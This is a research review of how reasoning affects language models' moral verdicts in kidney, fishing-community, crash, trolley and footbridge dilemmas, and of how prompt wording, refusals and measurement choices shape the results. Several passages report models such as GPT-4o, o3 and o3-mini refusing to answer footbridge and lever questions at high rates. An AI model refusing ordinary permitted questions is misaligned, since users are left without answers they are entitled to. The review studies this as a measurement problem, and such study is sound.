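*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* is the closest in design. Two patients need one kidney, and one of them smokes, drinks heavily or uses drugs. Across seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, thinking raised ratings of that patient's responsibility for missing out on the kidney by 0.56 on a five-point scale, but it did not make the models more willing to give the kidney to the other patient. The share of decisions left to chance rose from 81.5% to 88.0%, mostly because of two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the patient without the habit 32.8% of the time with thinking off and 1.7% with it on, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from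 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five rarely chose that patient in either mode. Question format had a larger effect on the overall share left to chance, which fell from 83% to 64% when each question was put in a separate conversation.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether models acting as agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Without a moral instruction, the models killed more than 90% of the animals even with reasoning on, and turning reasoning off raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. With a moral instruction, more thinking reduced the killing in some models, though unevenly. It made no difference in Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Claude model Madur tested.

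The largest of these comparisons, and the only one that varies a clearly relevant feature, comes from Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. Each model played one of five members of a fishing community and voted on a proposal to remove one member permanently. Rehm varied how many people the lake could feed, whether the voter or someone else would be removed, and which notes, if any, came before the ballot. Five models provided 1,800 pairs of votes, one with thinking and one without. Thinking changed 252 votes from no to yes and 124 from yes to no:

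| What the lake can support | No to yes | Yes to no | Net change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 38 | 50 | −2.0 points |
| All five, but only with careful management | 108 | 50 | +9.7 points |
| Four members | 106 | 24 | +13.7 points |

Overall, 21% of votes changed. This figure is not directly comparable with Madur's 1% to 9%, because single votes are noisier than majorities of three. But noise should change about as many votes in each direction, so it does not easily explain the surplus of changes to yes. The 1,800 pairs are still weaker evidence than 1,800 independent pairs would be, because they come from five models answering the same 72 prompts five times each.

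One possible principle is that a community may remove a member only when the rest would otherwise die. Thinking made the votes respond more strongly to a feature relevant to this principle, but it did not make them follow the principle exactly. Approval rose even in the middle condition, where the prompt stated that all five could survive without a removal. Rehm also traced how votes changed as the lake shrank, using 840 sequences from seven models. With thinking, the number of sequences that approved removal only when the lake could feed four rose from 293 to 345, and the number that also approved it in the middle condition rose from 123 to 214. A cautious voter might defend those extra votes by arguing that careful management could fail, but that voter would be applying a different principle.

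Most of the net shift toward yes came from ballots on the voter's own removal, where 155 votes changed to yes and 44 to no. On ballots about someone else, 97 changed to yes and 80 to no. Without thinking, models were much less willing to remove themselves than to remove another member, and thinking narrowed that gap. If every member's survival counts equally, it doesn't matter who is removed, so this result supports the filter hypothesis.

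One of the notes allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The proposal on the ballot met none of these conditions. When the lake could feed only four, thinking raised approval from 34 to 53 of 70 votes on ballots without a note, but lowered it from 30 to 18 of 70 on ballots with this note. The drop alone could be chance, but there is clearer evidence that thinking affected the two kinds of ballot differently. Its effects differed by 44 percentage points, with an interval from 20 to 66. Thinking seems to have made the models apply the rule more strictly. Because the prompt supplied the rule, this may reflect better instruction-following rather than a stronger commitment to a principle of their own.

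The written reasons also changed differently from Madur's labels. In 94% of the votes that thinking turned from no to yes, the model reported an ethical concern both with and without thinking. Its reasons mentioned harm about as often in both conditions, but they mentioned necessity in 142 of the 252 cases with thinking, compared with 76 without. The models therefore still acknowledged the harm when they voted yes. They wrote these reasons after voting, so the counts can't show whether thinking about necessity changed their votes.

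## Do verdicts follow the stated principles more closely when reasoning comes first?

Models choose to save more lives when they reason before deciding, but this does not show that their verdicts follow the principles they cite. The main evidence on that question comes from Samway and colleagues, who asked models for reasons either before or after a decision in hundreds of trolley problems. Reasons given beforehand were more closely related to the decisions, but the researchers found this by comparing models with each other. To test whether a model follows its own principle, researchers have to check how that model's verdict changes across versions of a case.

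### The crash dilemmas

Samway and colleagues built 640 cases in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. They varied the people's age, gender, social status and fitness, for instance setting a boy against an elderly man or a doctor against a criminal. The groups were the same size in half of the cases, and one was larger in the rest, such as five people against one.

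One prompt asked the model to think step by step under the heading "Scratchpad" and then choose A or B. The other asked for the choice first and the reasons afterwards, so the choice was a direct answer. Most models answered every case five times. If a model refused or broke the format, the researchers asked again, for up to ten attempts in total.

To classify the reasons, the researchers read about 100 responses and listed 16 rationales, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The consequentialist ones include saving the greatest number, saving those with the longest life ahead and saving those who will contribute most to society. The deontological ones include treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable, choosing at random and following the law. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified the rationales in each response and ranked them by relevance.

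Two graduate students checked Gemini's labels, one on 64 responses and the other on eight. The labels scored about 0.82 on a scale where 1 means Gemini neither missed a label nor added a wrong one. All the checked responses came from two models that had reasoned before deciding, so the check doesn't cover explanations written after a decision or the much longer reasoning of reasoning models.

Some published examples show that the labels can mislead. One model, choosing between five men and five homeless people, wrote that it might be slightly better to save the group with the higher social standing, but then saved the homeless people. Gemini labelled this reasoning as picking at random and saving the underprivileged, although the reasoning had favoured the other group. Another model considered which of two elderly people might contribute more or have dependants, found no difference, and chose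 the woman because society tends to put women first. Gemini listed future contribution and dependants as the model's rationales, so a label can record a consideration that the model mentioned but did not use.

### Two measures

The *lives score* covers only the cases with unequal groups. In their preprint, Samway and colleagues define it as the share of possible extra lives that the model saves. Choosing five people over one saves four extra lives, while choosing two over one saves one. The conference version defines it as the share of the 320 unequal cases in which the model saves the larger group. The two definitions usually give different results. Suppose half the cases pit five people against one and half pit two against one. A model that always saved the five but saved the two only half the time would score 0.9 by lives and 0.75 by cases. Both versions of the paper report the same figures,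 so it is unclear which definition produced them. Under either definition, a model that guesses scores 0.5.

The *rationale gap* covers all 640 cases. The top-ranked rationale in a response has a weight of 1, the next a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. If C, D and O are the total weights of the consequentialist, deontological and other rationales, the gap is

G = (C − D) / (C + D + O).

The gap runs from −1, when all the reasons are deontological, to +1, when all are consequentialist. If a model's main reason is the number of lives and its second is equality, then C = 1 and D = 1/2, and the gap is 0.33. Reversing the order of the two reasons makes the gap −0.33.

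Averaged over all the models, the results were:

| What distinguishes the groups | Lives score, decision first → reasons first | Rationale gap, decision first → reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.610 → 0.783 | 0.576 → 0.364 |
| Gender | 0.672 → 0.820 | −0.003 → −0.143 |
| Social status | 0.632 → 0.769 | 0.103 → −0.042 |
| Fitness | 0.648 → 0.795 | 0.243 → 0.028 |
| All cases | 0.641 → 0.792 | 0.230 → 0.052 |

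Reasoning first raised the lives score and lowered the rationale gap in all four categories. With reasoning first, the overall gap was still slightly above zero, so the two kinds of reason were almost balanced. The paper's abstract describes chains of thought as favouring deontological principles, which is too strong for these averages.

The prompts differed in wording as well as order. When the researchers only swapped the headings, most models still wrote the "Scratchpad" part first, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in the decision-first prompt. Changes to a prompt can shift verdicts without adding any reasoning, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they moved their instructions. One changed word seems unlikely to explain a 15-point rise, but ruling it out would have required a control prompt.

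Reasoning might also have raised the lives score just by reducing guesswork. If a model guesses in a share *q* of the unequal cases and saves the larger group in the rest, its lives score is 1 − *q*/2. The observed rise would then mean that guessing fell from 72% of cases to 42%, with no change in the principle behind the other decisions. Less guessing would be an improvement for a model that cites the number of lives, but it would not mean that the model gives the number more weight. The preprint's appendix is compatible with this explanation, since among models that reasoned first, those with higher lives scores were also more likely to keep the same answer when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

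### How can a model save more lives for less consequentialist reasons?

The two measures cover different cases, which may be part of the answer. Cases with groups of equal size affect the rationale gap but not the lives score, because neither choice saves more people. Every model gave more deontological reasons in these cases than in the unequal ones, so the fall in the gap could come largely from them. We can't tell how much of the fall this explains, because Samway and colleagues report the averages for the two prompts by demographic category and not by group size.

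The labels also matter because several of the consequentialist rationales can support saving the smaller group. Suppose a model must choose between saving one doctor and saving five criminals. If it decides first, it might save the doctor and explain that doctors benefit society, which gives a rationale gap of +1. If it reasons first, it might write that all lives have equal value and that five is more than one, and then save the criminals. With equality ranked above number, the gap is −0.33. The second answer therefore counts as less consequentialist, even though it saves four more people.

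The appeal to equality is labelled deontological, but a utilitarian who counts every life once could make it too. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that many of their rationales do not belong to a single theory. Across models, appeals to equality and appeals to the number of lives both had a strong positive correlation with the lives score. The rationale gap as a whole had no strong correlation with that score, so how consequentialist a model sounds is evidently a poor predictor of how many people it saves.

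Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide before reasoning rely on associations they learned in training about different kinds of people, and then justify the choice by its consequences. This explanation fits the doctor example, but they did not test it.

Their comparison of training methods also shows that reasons and decisions can change separately. They compared Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with 12 versions trained further on different sets of preferred and rejected answers. All of them reasoned before deciding. The lives score changed by between −0.02 and +0.09, while the rationale gap changed by between −0.05 and +0.24. In two OLMo 2 models, with 32 billion and 13 billion parameters, similar training raised the lives score by 0.04 and 0.06 but lowered the rationale gap by 0.12 and 0.15. Training can therefore make a model's stated reasons more or less consequentialist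 while its decisions save slightly more people in both cases.

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research review, interprets the difference between reasons given before and after a decision as a sign that models have no stable ethical framework. The difference does suggest instability, since the dilemmas are the same under both prompts. But a change of rationale between dilemmas with equal groups and those with unequal groups is weaker evidence, because one principle can produce it. Someone who believes every life counts equally will count lives when the groups differ in size and may toss a coin when the sizes are equal.

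### Six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models

Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Lives score | Rationale gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | −0.09 → 0.18 |
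| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | 0.95 → 1.00 | −0.23 → −0.01 |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B, thinking off → on | 0.92 → 0.94 | −0.04 → 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

Each pair here compares an ordinary model prompted to reason before deciding with a model trained to reason. The lives score was higher for the trained reasoner in every pair, by an average of 13 points. The rationale gap was also higher in five pairs, so the reasons were more consequentialist overall. In the earlier comparison, prompting a model to reason raised the lives score but lowered the rationale gap. The two results are compatible because the baseline in that comparison was direct answers, whereas the ordinary models here were already reasoning.

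Samway and colleagues suggest that the training may have made these models better at weighing numbers. The evidence is limited. With only six pairs, the average changes are barely significant (p = 0.043 for the lives score and p = 0.041 for the gap). The largest gains are in the Llama pairs, where DeepSeek trained the reasoning versions on text that R1 had written, so they may have learned R1's choices as well as its way of reasoning. The two Qwen 3 pairs are the best matched because each compares a single model with thinking off and on. They gained only 2 and 5 points, but they started at 0.92 and 0.95, so they had little room to improve.

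The reasoning models also ran at a lower temperature than the ordinary ones (0.6 versus 1.0), even in the Qwen 3 pairs. A lower temperature may make a model that already leans towards the larger group choose it more often, which could partly explain the small gains in the Qwen 3 and DeepSeek pairs.

### Reasons that predict decisions across models

Samway and colleagues calculated how often each model used each of the 16 rationales, then checked whether models that used a rationale more often had higher or lower lives scores. The correlations were generally much stronger when the reasons came before the decision than when they came after. The researchers take this as a sign that a chain of thought gives a more faithful picture of how a model decides than a later explanation does, though they note that they can't establish causality.

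The correlation compares models, and a pattern across models need not hold within any of them. In this invented example, three models each answer 100 cases with unequal groups:

| Model | Cases in which it cites the number of lives | Saves the larger group when it cites the number | Saves the larger group when it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 60% |
| B | 40 | 28 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 70% |
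| C | 60 | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80% |

Across the three models, those that cite the number of lives more often also save the larger group more often, and the correlation is perfect. But within each model, citing the number makes no difference. Model C, for example, saves the larger group 80% of the time whether or not it mentions the number. Inferring something about individual cases from a pattern among groups is called the *ecological fallacy*.

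A pattern like this can arise if something else about the models, plausibly their general ability, affects both their reasons and their decisions. Samway and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. More capable models saved more lives under both prompts. When they reasoned first, they also gave more consequentialist reasons in the unequal cases and more deontological ones in the equal cases.

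General ability alone does not explain why the correlations are stronger when the reasons come first. The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but the correlations could also be stronger because a chain of thought usually ends by stating which group the model should save, and the model then only has to repeat it. The decision would match the reasons even if the model was already going to pick that group and generated reasons to fit. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning text and seeing whether the decision changes.

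Older evidence also suggests that the principles a model endorses may be a poor predictor of its verdicts. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study that compared answers to questionnaires about general moral values with judgments of concrete situations. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered each type of question fairly consistently, but the values they endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

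### A test within cases

A better test would measure principle tracking, by changing the feature that a model cites and counting how often its verdict changes as the principle requires. The crash dilemmas are well suited to this, because a researcher can change the numbers and the ages separately:

| Version | Option A | Option B | Verdict if the model should save the most lives | Verdict if the model should save the young first |
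|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One girl | Two elderly women | B | A |
| Numbers changed | Five girls | Two elderly women | A | A |
| Ages exchanged | One elderly woman | Two girls | B | B |
| Time of day changed | One girl | Two elderly women | B | A |

Suppose a model chooses B in the original case and says it did so because more people will live. Its verdict should change to A when there are five girls and stay at B when the ages or the time of day change. If its verdict changes with the time of day, or if it chooses B in all four versions, it is not following the principle it cited. Researchers need the version that swaps the ages to distinguish a model that follows the numbers from one that reacts to any change in the people involved.

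Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's method can be used to make the irrelevant change. They instruct a model to rewrite a dilemma by changing exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day. The model must not change relationships, intentions or outcomes, and it can edit only about 10% of the text. A person should still check the rewrites, since the model has to judge what is irrelevant.

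The researcher would run all four versions with reasons first and with the decision first, using the same headings in both prompts. Each version needs several runs to measure how much verdicts vary by chance, and a copy with the options reversed to reveal any preference for A or B. If reasoning ties verdicts to principles, putting the reasons first should increase tracking without making verdicts change more often in the versions where the principle requires them to stay the same.

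The model should also state its principle in each version. For tests with paraphrases, *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* similarly proposes coding the verdict together with the reasons relevant to it, under a rule fixed in advance. This would show if a model's principle changes between versions from saving the most lives to saving the young.

The existing results give only a rough estimate of how well verdicts follow the numbers. Suppose every unequal case had a partner in which the two groups exchanged sizes. A model with a lives score of *U*, counted by cases, fails to save the larger group in 1 − *U* of them. If each failure falls in a different pair, the model saves the larger group both times in 2*U* − 1 of the pairs. If the failures always come two to a pair, it does so in *U* of the pairs. The range is therefore 28% to 64% when the decision comes first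 and 58% to 79% when the reasons come first. Reasoning probably made verdicts follow the numbers more often, but the ranges overlap, so the averages can't prove it. The averages also don't show which principle the model cited in each pair.

Samway and colleagues varied the group sizes and recorded the rationales for each response, so they may already have the data to check, for each model, whether verdicts follow group size more closely when the rationale mentions the number of lives.

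### Adding relevant context

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) comes closest to testing relevant changes in a varied set of dilemmas. It starts with 302 dilemmas from an earlier collection, MoralChoice. In each, one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as those against killing or breaking the law. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

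Sauter and Schirmer then used GPT-4o to add three kinds of context to the dilemmas and reviewed the results by hand. The added text spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the people at risk close to the person deciding, for instance by replacing the hostages with "your family". Not every dilemma suited all three. Each of 22 models answered each version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question wordings and two option orders.

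Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on them. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, spelling out the benefits raised the share choosing to break the rule by 8.3 points, less than describing suffering (10.5 points) or involving someone close (12.2 points). The researchers had asked people to answer by gut feeling, which may explain part of the difference between people and models.

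Results varied widely between cases, which the averages don't show. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT-4 and Claude models completely reversed their choice when the text mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety. In cases about assisted death, a more vivid description of the patient's agony moved people but did not change most models' choices.

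Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning off in their main tests, so those results apply only to direct answers. In a small additional test, they turned it on for two models. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of context added to the chance of breaking the rule:

| Model | Added context | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Benefits | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Suffering | 3.7 | 3.1 |
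| GPT-5.1 | Close relationship | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Benefits | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Suffering | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Close relationship | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Five of the six differences are no larger than 1.5 points. The exception is Qwen3-8B's response to the benefits, which fell by about a third. These results show little sign that reasoning made the two models' verdicts more responsive to the added context. But averages can stay the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions.

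The relevance of the added context is also debatable. A close relationship matters if people have special duties to their families, but not if every life counts equally. The relevance of vivid suffering is even less clear, and Kilov and colleagues treated emotional anecdotes as irrelevant in their own test. Spelling out a benefit might only draw attention to something the original case already implied, which would make the shift a framing effect. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they had no control with morally irrelevant added text, so some of the shifts might come from adding any text at all.

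Reasoning hardly changed Qwen3-8B's answers to the original dilemmas, but it made the model about 5 points less likely to break the rule when the text spelled out the benefits of doing so. With reasoning, its verdicts therefore followed its principle more closely if that principle was to keep the rule whatever the benefits, but less closely if it was to prevent the most harm. Either is possible, because Sauter and Schirmer asked the model only for its choice.

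## Does reasoning make models more utilitarian or only more decisive?

OpenAI's reasoning models gave clearer answers than GPT-4o in the lever case, and under some wordings they were far more willing to push a man off a footbridge. Neither result shows that reasoning makes a model utilitarian, because the answers depend heavily on the wording and the models gave no reasons for them.

In both cases one person dies and five live. Pulling the lever saves the five by diverting the trolley, which would work just as well if the siding were empty. Pushing the man saves them only because his body stops the trolley. A principle that only counts lives permits both acts. A ban on using a person as a means permits pulling the lever but not pushing the man, and a strict ban on killing forbids both.

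The push also differs in that the bystander kills with their own hands. Philosophers use the loop case to separate this feature from using a person's body to save the others. The siding curves back towards the five, so they survive only if the trolley hits the one person there, but the bystander touches only a lever. In Madur's comparison, with thinking off, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 permitted the loop but not the push, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 permitted neither. Models that all reject the push may therefore be responding to different features.

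### The claim of a utilitarian turn

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They sent each model 1,000 requests per dilemma. They named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and told the model to answer only yes or no and give the number of people who would die. They asked for the number to check for misunderstandings, but this may also have drawn attention to the number of lives.

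| Case | Model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Lever | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues call this a "utilitarian turn". They cite Greene's link between deliberation and utilitarian judgment, and ask whether logically stronger models tend toward moral arithmetic because personal rights are harder to operationalise. They acknowledge that they tested one company's models and did not vary the prompt.

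In their figures, whether o1-mini treated the two cases more alike than GPT-4o did depends on which responses are counted. The *trolley-footbridge gap* is the share of yes answers to the lever minus the share to the push. Counting every response, the gap was about 42 points for GPT-4o and 59 for o1-mini, so o1-mini distinguished the cases more. Without refusals, the gaps were 42 and 39. Without unclear answers as well, they were 57 and 33, so o1-mini distinguished the cases less.

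The two models may also differ in size. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that, in a set of crash dilemmas, the full o1 model followed GPT-4o's pattern, whereas o1-mini had an extreme preference for saving the larger group. Both o1 models reason before answering, so this preference could be a peculiarity of the small model.

### Four models and four wordings

Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model without reasoning. He kept the original prompt and sent each model 1,000 requests per dilemma. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 30% of the time, o3 87% and o3-mini 100%. These results resemble the earlier one, but GPT-4o-mini also answered yes 99% of the time, so evidently a model can answer yes almost every time without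 reasoning.

He then sent 100 requests for each combination of model, dilemma and wording. One new wording reversed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". Another described the scenario in full instead of naming it. A third, which he calls neutral, named the dilemma but asked whether the act was "morally permissible". Each cell below gives the percentage of yes answers to the lever, minus the percentage of yes answers to the push, and the resulting gap:

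| Model | Original | Order reversed | Described in full | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 − 0 = 14 | 14 − 0 = 14 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 − 7 = 93 | 88 − 0 = 88 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 92 = 8 |
| o3-mini | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 71 = 29 | 100 − 53 = 47 |
| o3 | 86 − 5 = 81 | 94 − 6 = 88 | 94 − 43 = 51 | 97 − 9 = 88 |

Both reasoning models show a much larger gap between diverting a threat and using a person than GPT-4o does with the original prompt, but a much smaller one when the prompt describes the scenario. A researcher who used only one wording could have reported that reasoning sharpens this distinction or that it weakens it, depending on the wording.

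### What GPT-4o's refusals conceal

Across wordings of the lever case, GPT-4o's yes rate ranged from 14% to 100%, while the two reasoning models stayed between 86% and 100%. Most of GPT-4o's variation comes from responses that gave no verdict. On the original wording in this test, it said yes 14 times and no 17 times, gave no clear answer 48 times and refused 21 times. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice ("Should I...?") triggered safety behaviour, which hid a utilitarian default that all four models share. On this view, reasoning made the lever answers more robust but not more utilitarian.

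His data support his claim about refusals better than his claim about a hidden default. In the larger run, the clear answers were 303 yes and 207 no, a more even split than we would expect if the refusals were only hiding a settled yes. When he asked GPT-4o "Should you pull the lever?", it answered yes 38 times and no 59 times and never refused, so rewording the question changed which answer was more common as well as how often the model refused.

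The request for advice can't be the whole cause of the refusals either, because the full description also included the question "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time. Naming the dilemma without describing it seems to matter too. Some of the unclear answers in the larger run were requests for the scenario details that the prompt had left out.

The lever case also doesn't show that the shared default is utilitarian, because a ban on using people as a means permits pulling the lever too. Answering yes to the neutral question is even weaker evidence, since a utilitarian would say that pulling the lever is required, not just allowed.

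### Refusals to push

Refusals are a bigger problem in the footbridge case, where they came mainly from the reasoning models. On the original wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and o3 refused 55% of the time.

Some researchers count refusals as decisions. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) put 90 dilemmas to ten models and recorded any refusal or unreadable answer as the outcome that follows if nobody acts. They argue that inaction has foreseeable consequences. This is a fair point about what happens when someone relies on the model, but the rule is a poor guide to the model's principles. Under it, o3-mini would have decided against pushing 98% of the time on the original wording and 29% of the time on the full description. Singh and colleagues found that nine of their ten models put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. Readers need the refusal rates,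 which the paper reports separately, to judge how far this result depends on counting refusals as inaction.

Dropping refusals, as Pfeffer and colleagues did in their graph, assumes that the refused requests would have split like the answered ones. Himmelreich's results give reason to doubt it:

| Model | Wording | Yes to pushing | No | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Original | 2% | 12% | 86% |
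| o3-mini | Order reversed | 2% | 46% | 52% |
| o3-mini | Described in full | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| o3 | Original | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| o3 | Order reversed | 6% | 66% | 28% |
| o3 | Described in full | 43% | 27% | 30% |

When the order of the answer words changed, refusals fell and "no" answers increased. When the prompt described the scenario, refusals fell again, but most answers were "yes". The refusals therefore do not reflect one fixed opinion that a better coding rule could recover.

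### More decisive in one case, less in the other

In the lever case, the reasoning models were more decisive than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini was just as decisive without reasoning. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o was more decisive than the reasoning models. Its answer was no at least 97% of the time under every wording, while o3-mini and o3 refused or gave both answers to the same prompt.

Greater decisiveness alone can't explain the reasoning models' yes answers to the push. In Huang's formula, greater decisiveness turns a slight leaning into a near-certain verdict but doesn't change its direction. GPT-4o leans strongly towards no, so it would still say no if it were more decisive. To reach 71% yes, o3-mini must lean towards yes, at least under that wording. But o3-mini is a different model, and its leaning could come from any part of its training.

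It is hard to credit reasoning with the difference between the models, because the difference between the small models changes direction with the question. On the full description, the yes rate for pushing was 43 points higher in o3 than in GPT-4o, and 71 points higher in o3-mini than in GPT-4o-mini. On the neutral wording, it was 9 points higher in o3 than in GPT-4o, but 39 points lower in o3-mini than in GPT-4o-mini.

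GPT-4o-mini's 92% on the neutral wording is hard to interpret, because the model also said yes 91% of the time in another test, where Himmelreich reversed the answers to the lever question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. It can't simply prefer the word "yes", since it said no to pushing at least 93% of the time on the other three wordings, but its yes answers are weak evidence of a view about lives.

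The answers from o3 look inconsistent in another way. It said the user should push in 43% of its responses to the full description, but called pushing permissible in only 9% of its responses to the neutral wording. Anything a person should do is also permissible, so the second figure ought to be at least as high. However, the first prompt describes the case and asks for advice, while the second names the case and asks about permissibility. A prompt that described the footbridge case and asked whether pushing was permissible would show which difference mattered, but the study did not include one.

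### Two readings of the smaller gap

The full description is probably the best of the four wordings for comparing the cases, because it doesn't depend on the model's recall of the dilemma. With that wording, the gap is 100 points for GPT-4o, 51 for o3 and 29 for o3-mini. With 100 requests per cell, sampling error is about 10 points, too little to explain these differences. Excluding o3's refusals reduces its gap to 39 points.

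GPT-4o distinguished perfectly between diverting a threat and using a person's body to save others. The reasoning models often ignored this difference, which brought their verdicts on the two cases closer together. This is a loss of sensitivity if it matters whether a rescue uses a person's body, but an improvement if only the number of deaths matters. Samway and colleagues' finding that reasoning models save more lives in crash dilemmas does not support the second interpretation, because those dilemmas do not contrast diverting a threat with using a person.

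Neither principle fits o3-mini's answers exactly. If it counted lives consistently, it would have said yes to pushing all 100 times, and if it applied a ban on using people, it would never have said yes. It said yes 71 times. Here are three invented models that would produce the same result:

| Model | Principle cited in the 71 yes answers | Principle cited in the 29 no answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Save the most lives | Save the most lives |
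| B | Save the most lives | Never use a person as a means |
| C | Avoid blame for five deaths | Avoid blame for one death |

Model A has one principle and breaks it 29 times. Model B never contradicts the principle it cites, but it changes principle when the same prompt is repeated. Model C never appeals to the number of lives for its own sake. All three have the same yes rate and gap, so we can't tell from the verdicts which one o3-mini resembles. The prompt didn't ask for reasons, and OpenAI does not show the reasoning tokens that o3 and o3-mini produce.

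The same ambiguity exists in research on people. *On the Wrong Track* accepts for the sake of argument that people deliberate more when they approve of pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma, but denies that this makes their reasoning utilitarian, since virtually all of them make deontological judgments in other contexts.

### What stated reasons add

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, recorded the models' reasons as well as their verdicts. Seven of the eight models approved of pulling the lever, and six of those refused to push. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, approved of both because the numbers were the same. Its answer supports the reading that a model consistently counts lives, at least in these two cases. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case, which the researchers recorded separately from a no.

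The models' reasons also reveal inconsistencies that are not visible from their verdicts alone. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick approved of pulling the lever to minimise harm but rejected the push because one should not actively kill. Pulling the lever also actively kills someone, so the same reason would rule it out. Claude Opus 4.1 objected that the push uses a person as an instrument, which does not rule out pulling the lever. Neuman and colleagues did not compare answers with and without reasoning, so their study shows how to separate the two readings but not which one describes the effect of reasoning.

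The principles in Madur's published examples show a similar conflict in newer models. GPT-5.5's principle in the lever case was to minimise loss of life when every option involves harm. That principle also requires the push, but GPT-5.5's answer was not to push. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 showed much the same conflict. The lever principle could have been shorthand for "minimise deaths unless that means using someone", which fits both verdicts and GPT-5.5's explanation that the one worker was not being used as a means. Testing this would require asking the model for exceptions to its principle before showing it the second case.

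### How far the results reach

Himmelreich tested four OpenAI models dating from July 2024 to April 2025, but did not run any of them both with and without reasoning. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they could not say, for instance, that pushing is wrong but excusable.

GPT-4o's yes rate on the original lever prompt shifted by 16 points in nine days, while the other models' rates on that prompt moved by about a point or less. On the footbridge prompt, o3's yes rate fell from 10% to 5%, and the rest changed by less than two points. All the wording results come from the later session, so the nine-day drift does not explain the differences between wordings. It does make the comparison with the original study less reliable, because that study's GPT-4o figures are even older.

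There is little independent evidence that reasoning favours utilitarian verdicts. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* covers taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. It reports that reasoning-enabled models tended towards "consequentialist or rule-based choices", which could describe either pushing a man to his death to save five people or refusing to because a rule forbids it.

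## Does reasoning reduce the influence of irrelevant details, viewpoint and instructions?

In one small model, reasoning nearly removed the influence of an unpleasant but irrelevant story on clear-cut moral choices. Reasoning did much less to keep verdicts stable when researchers changed the instructions around a dilemma, and the language in which a model reasons can also shift its verdicts. Researchers can test whether reasoning reduces an irrelevant influence only if that influence is strong without reasoning. Madur's rewordings, for example, rarely changed a verdict even with thinking off, so thinking had little influence to reduce.

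### Emotional stories before a dilemma

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* uses 30 short texts and 30 images, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man at a train station grabs your sleeve. In a neutral one, you brush hairspray out of your hair after a party. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could excuse a person from ordinary duties. They placed each text before a dilemma, joined the two with the word "Later", and compared the model's choices with and without the text.

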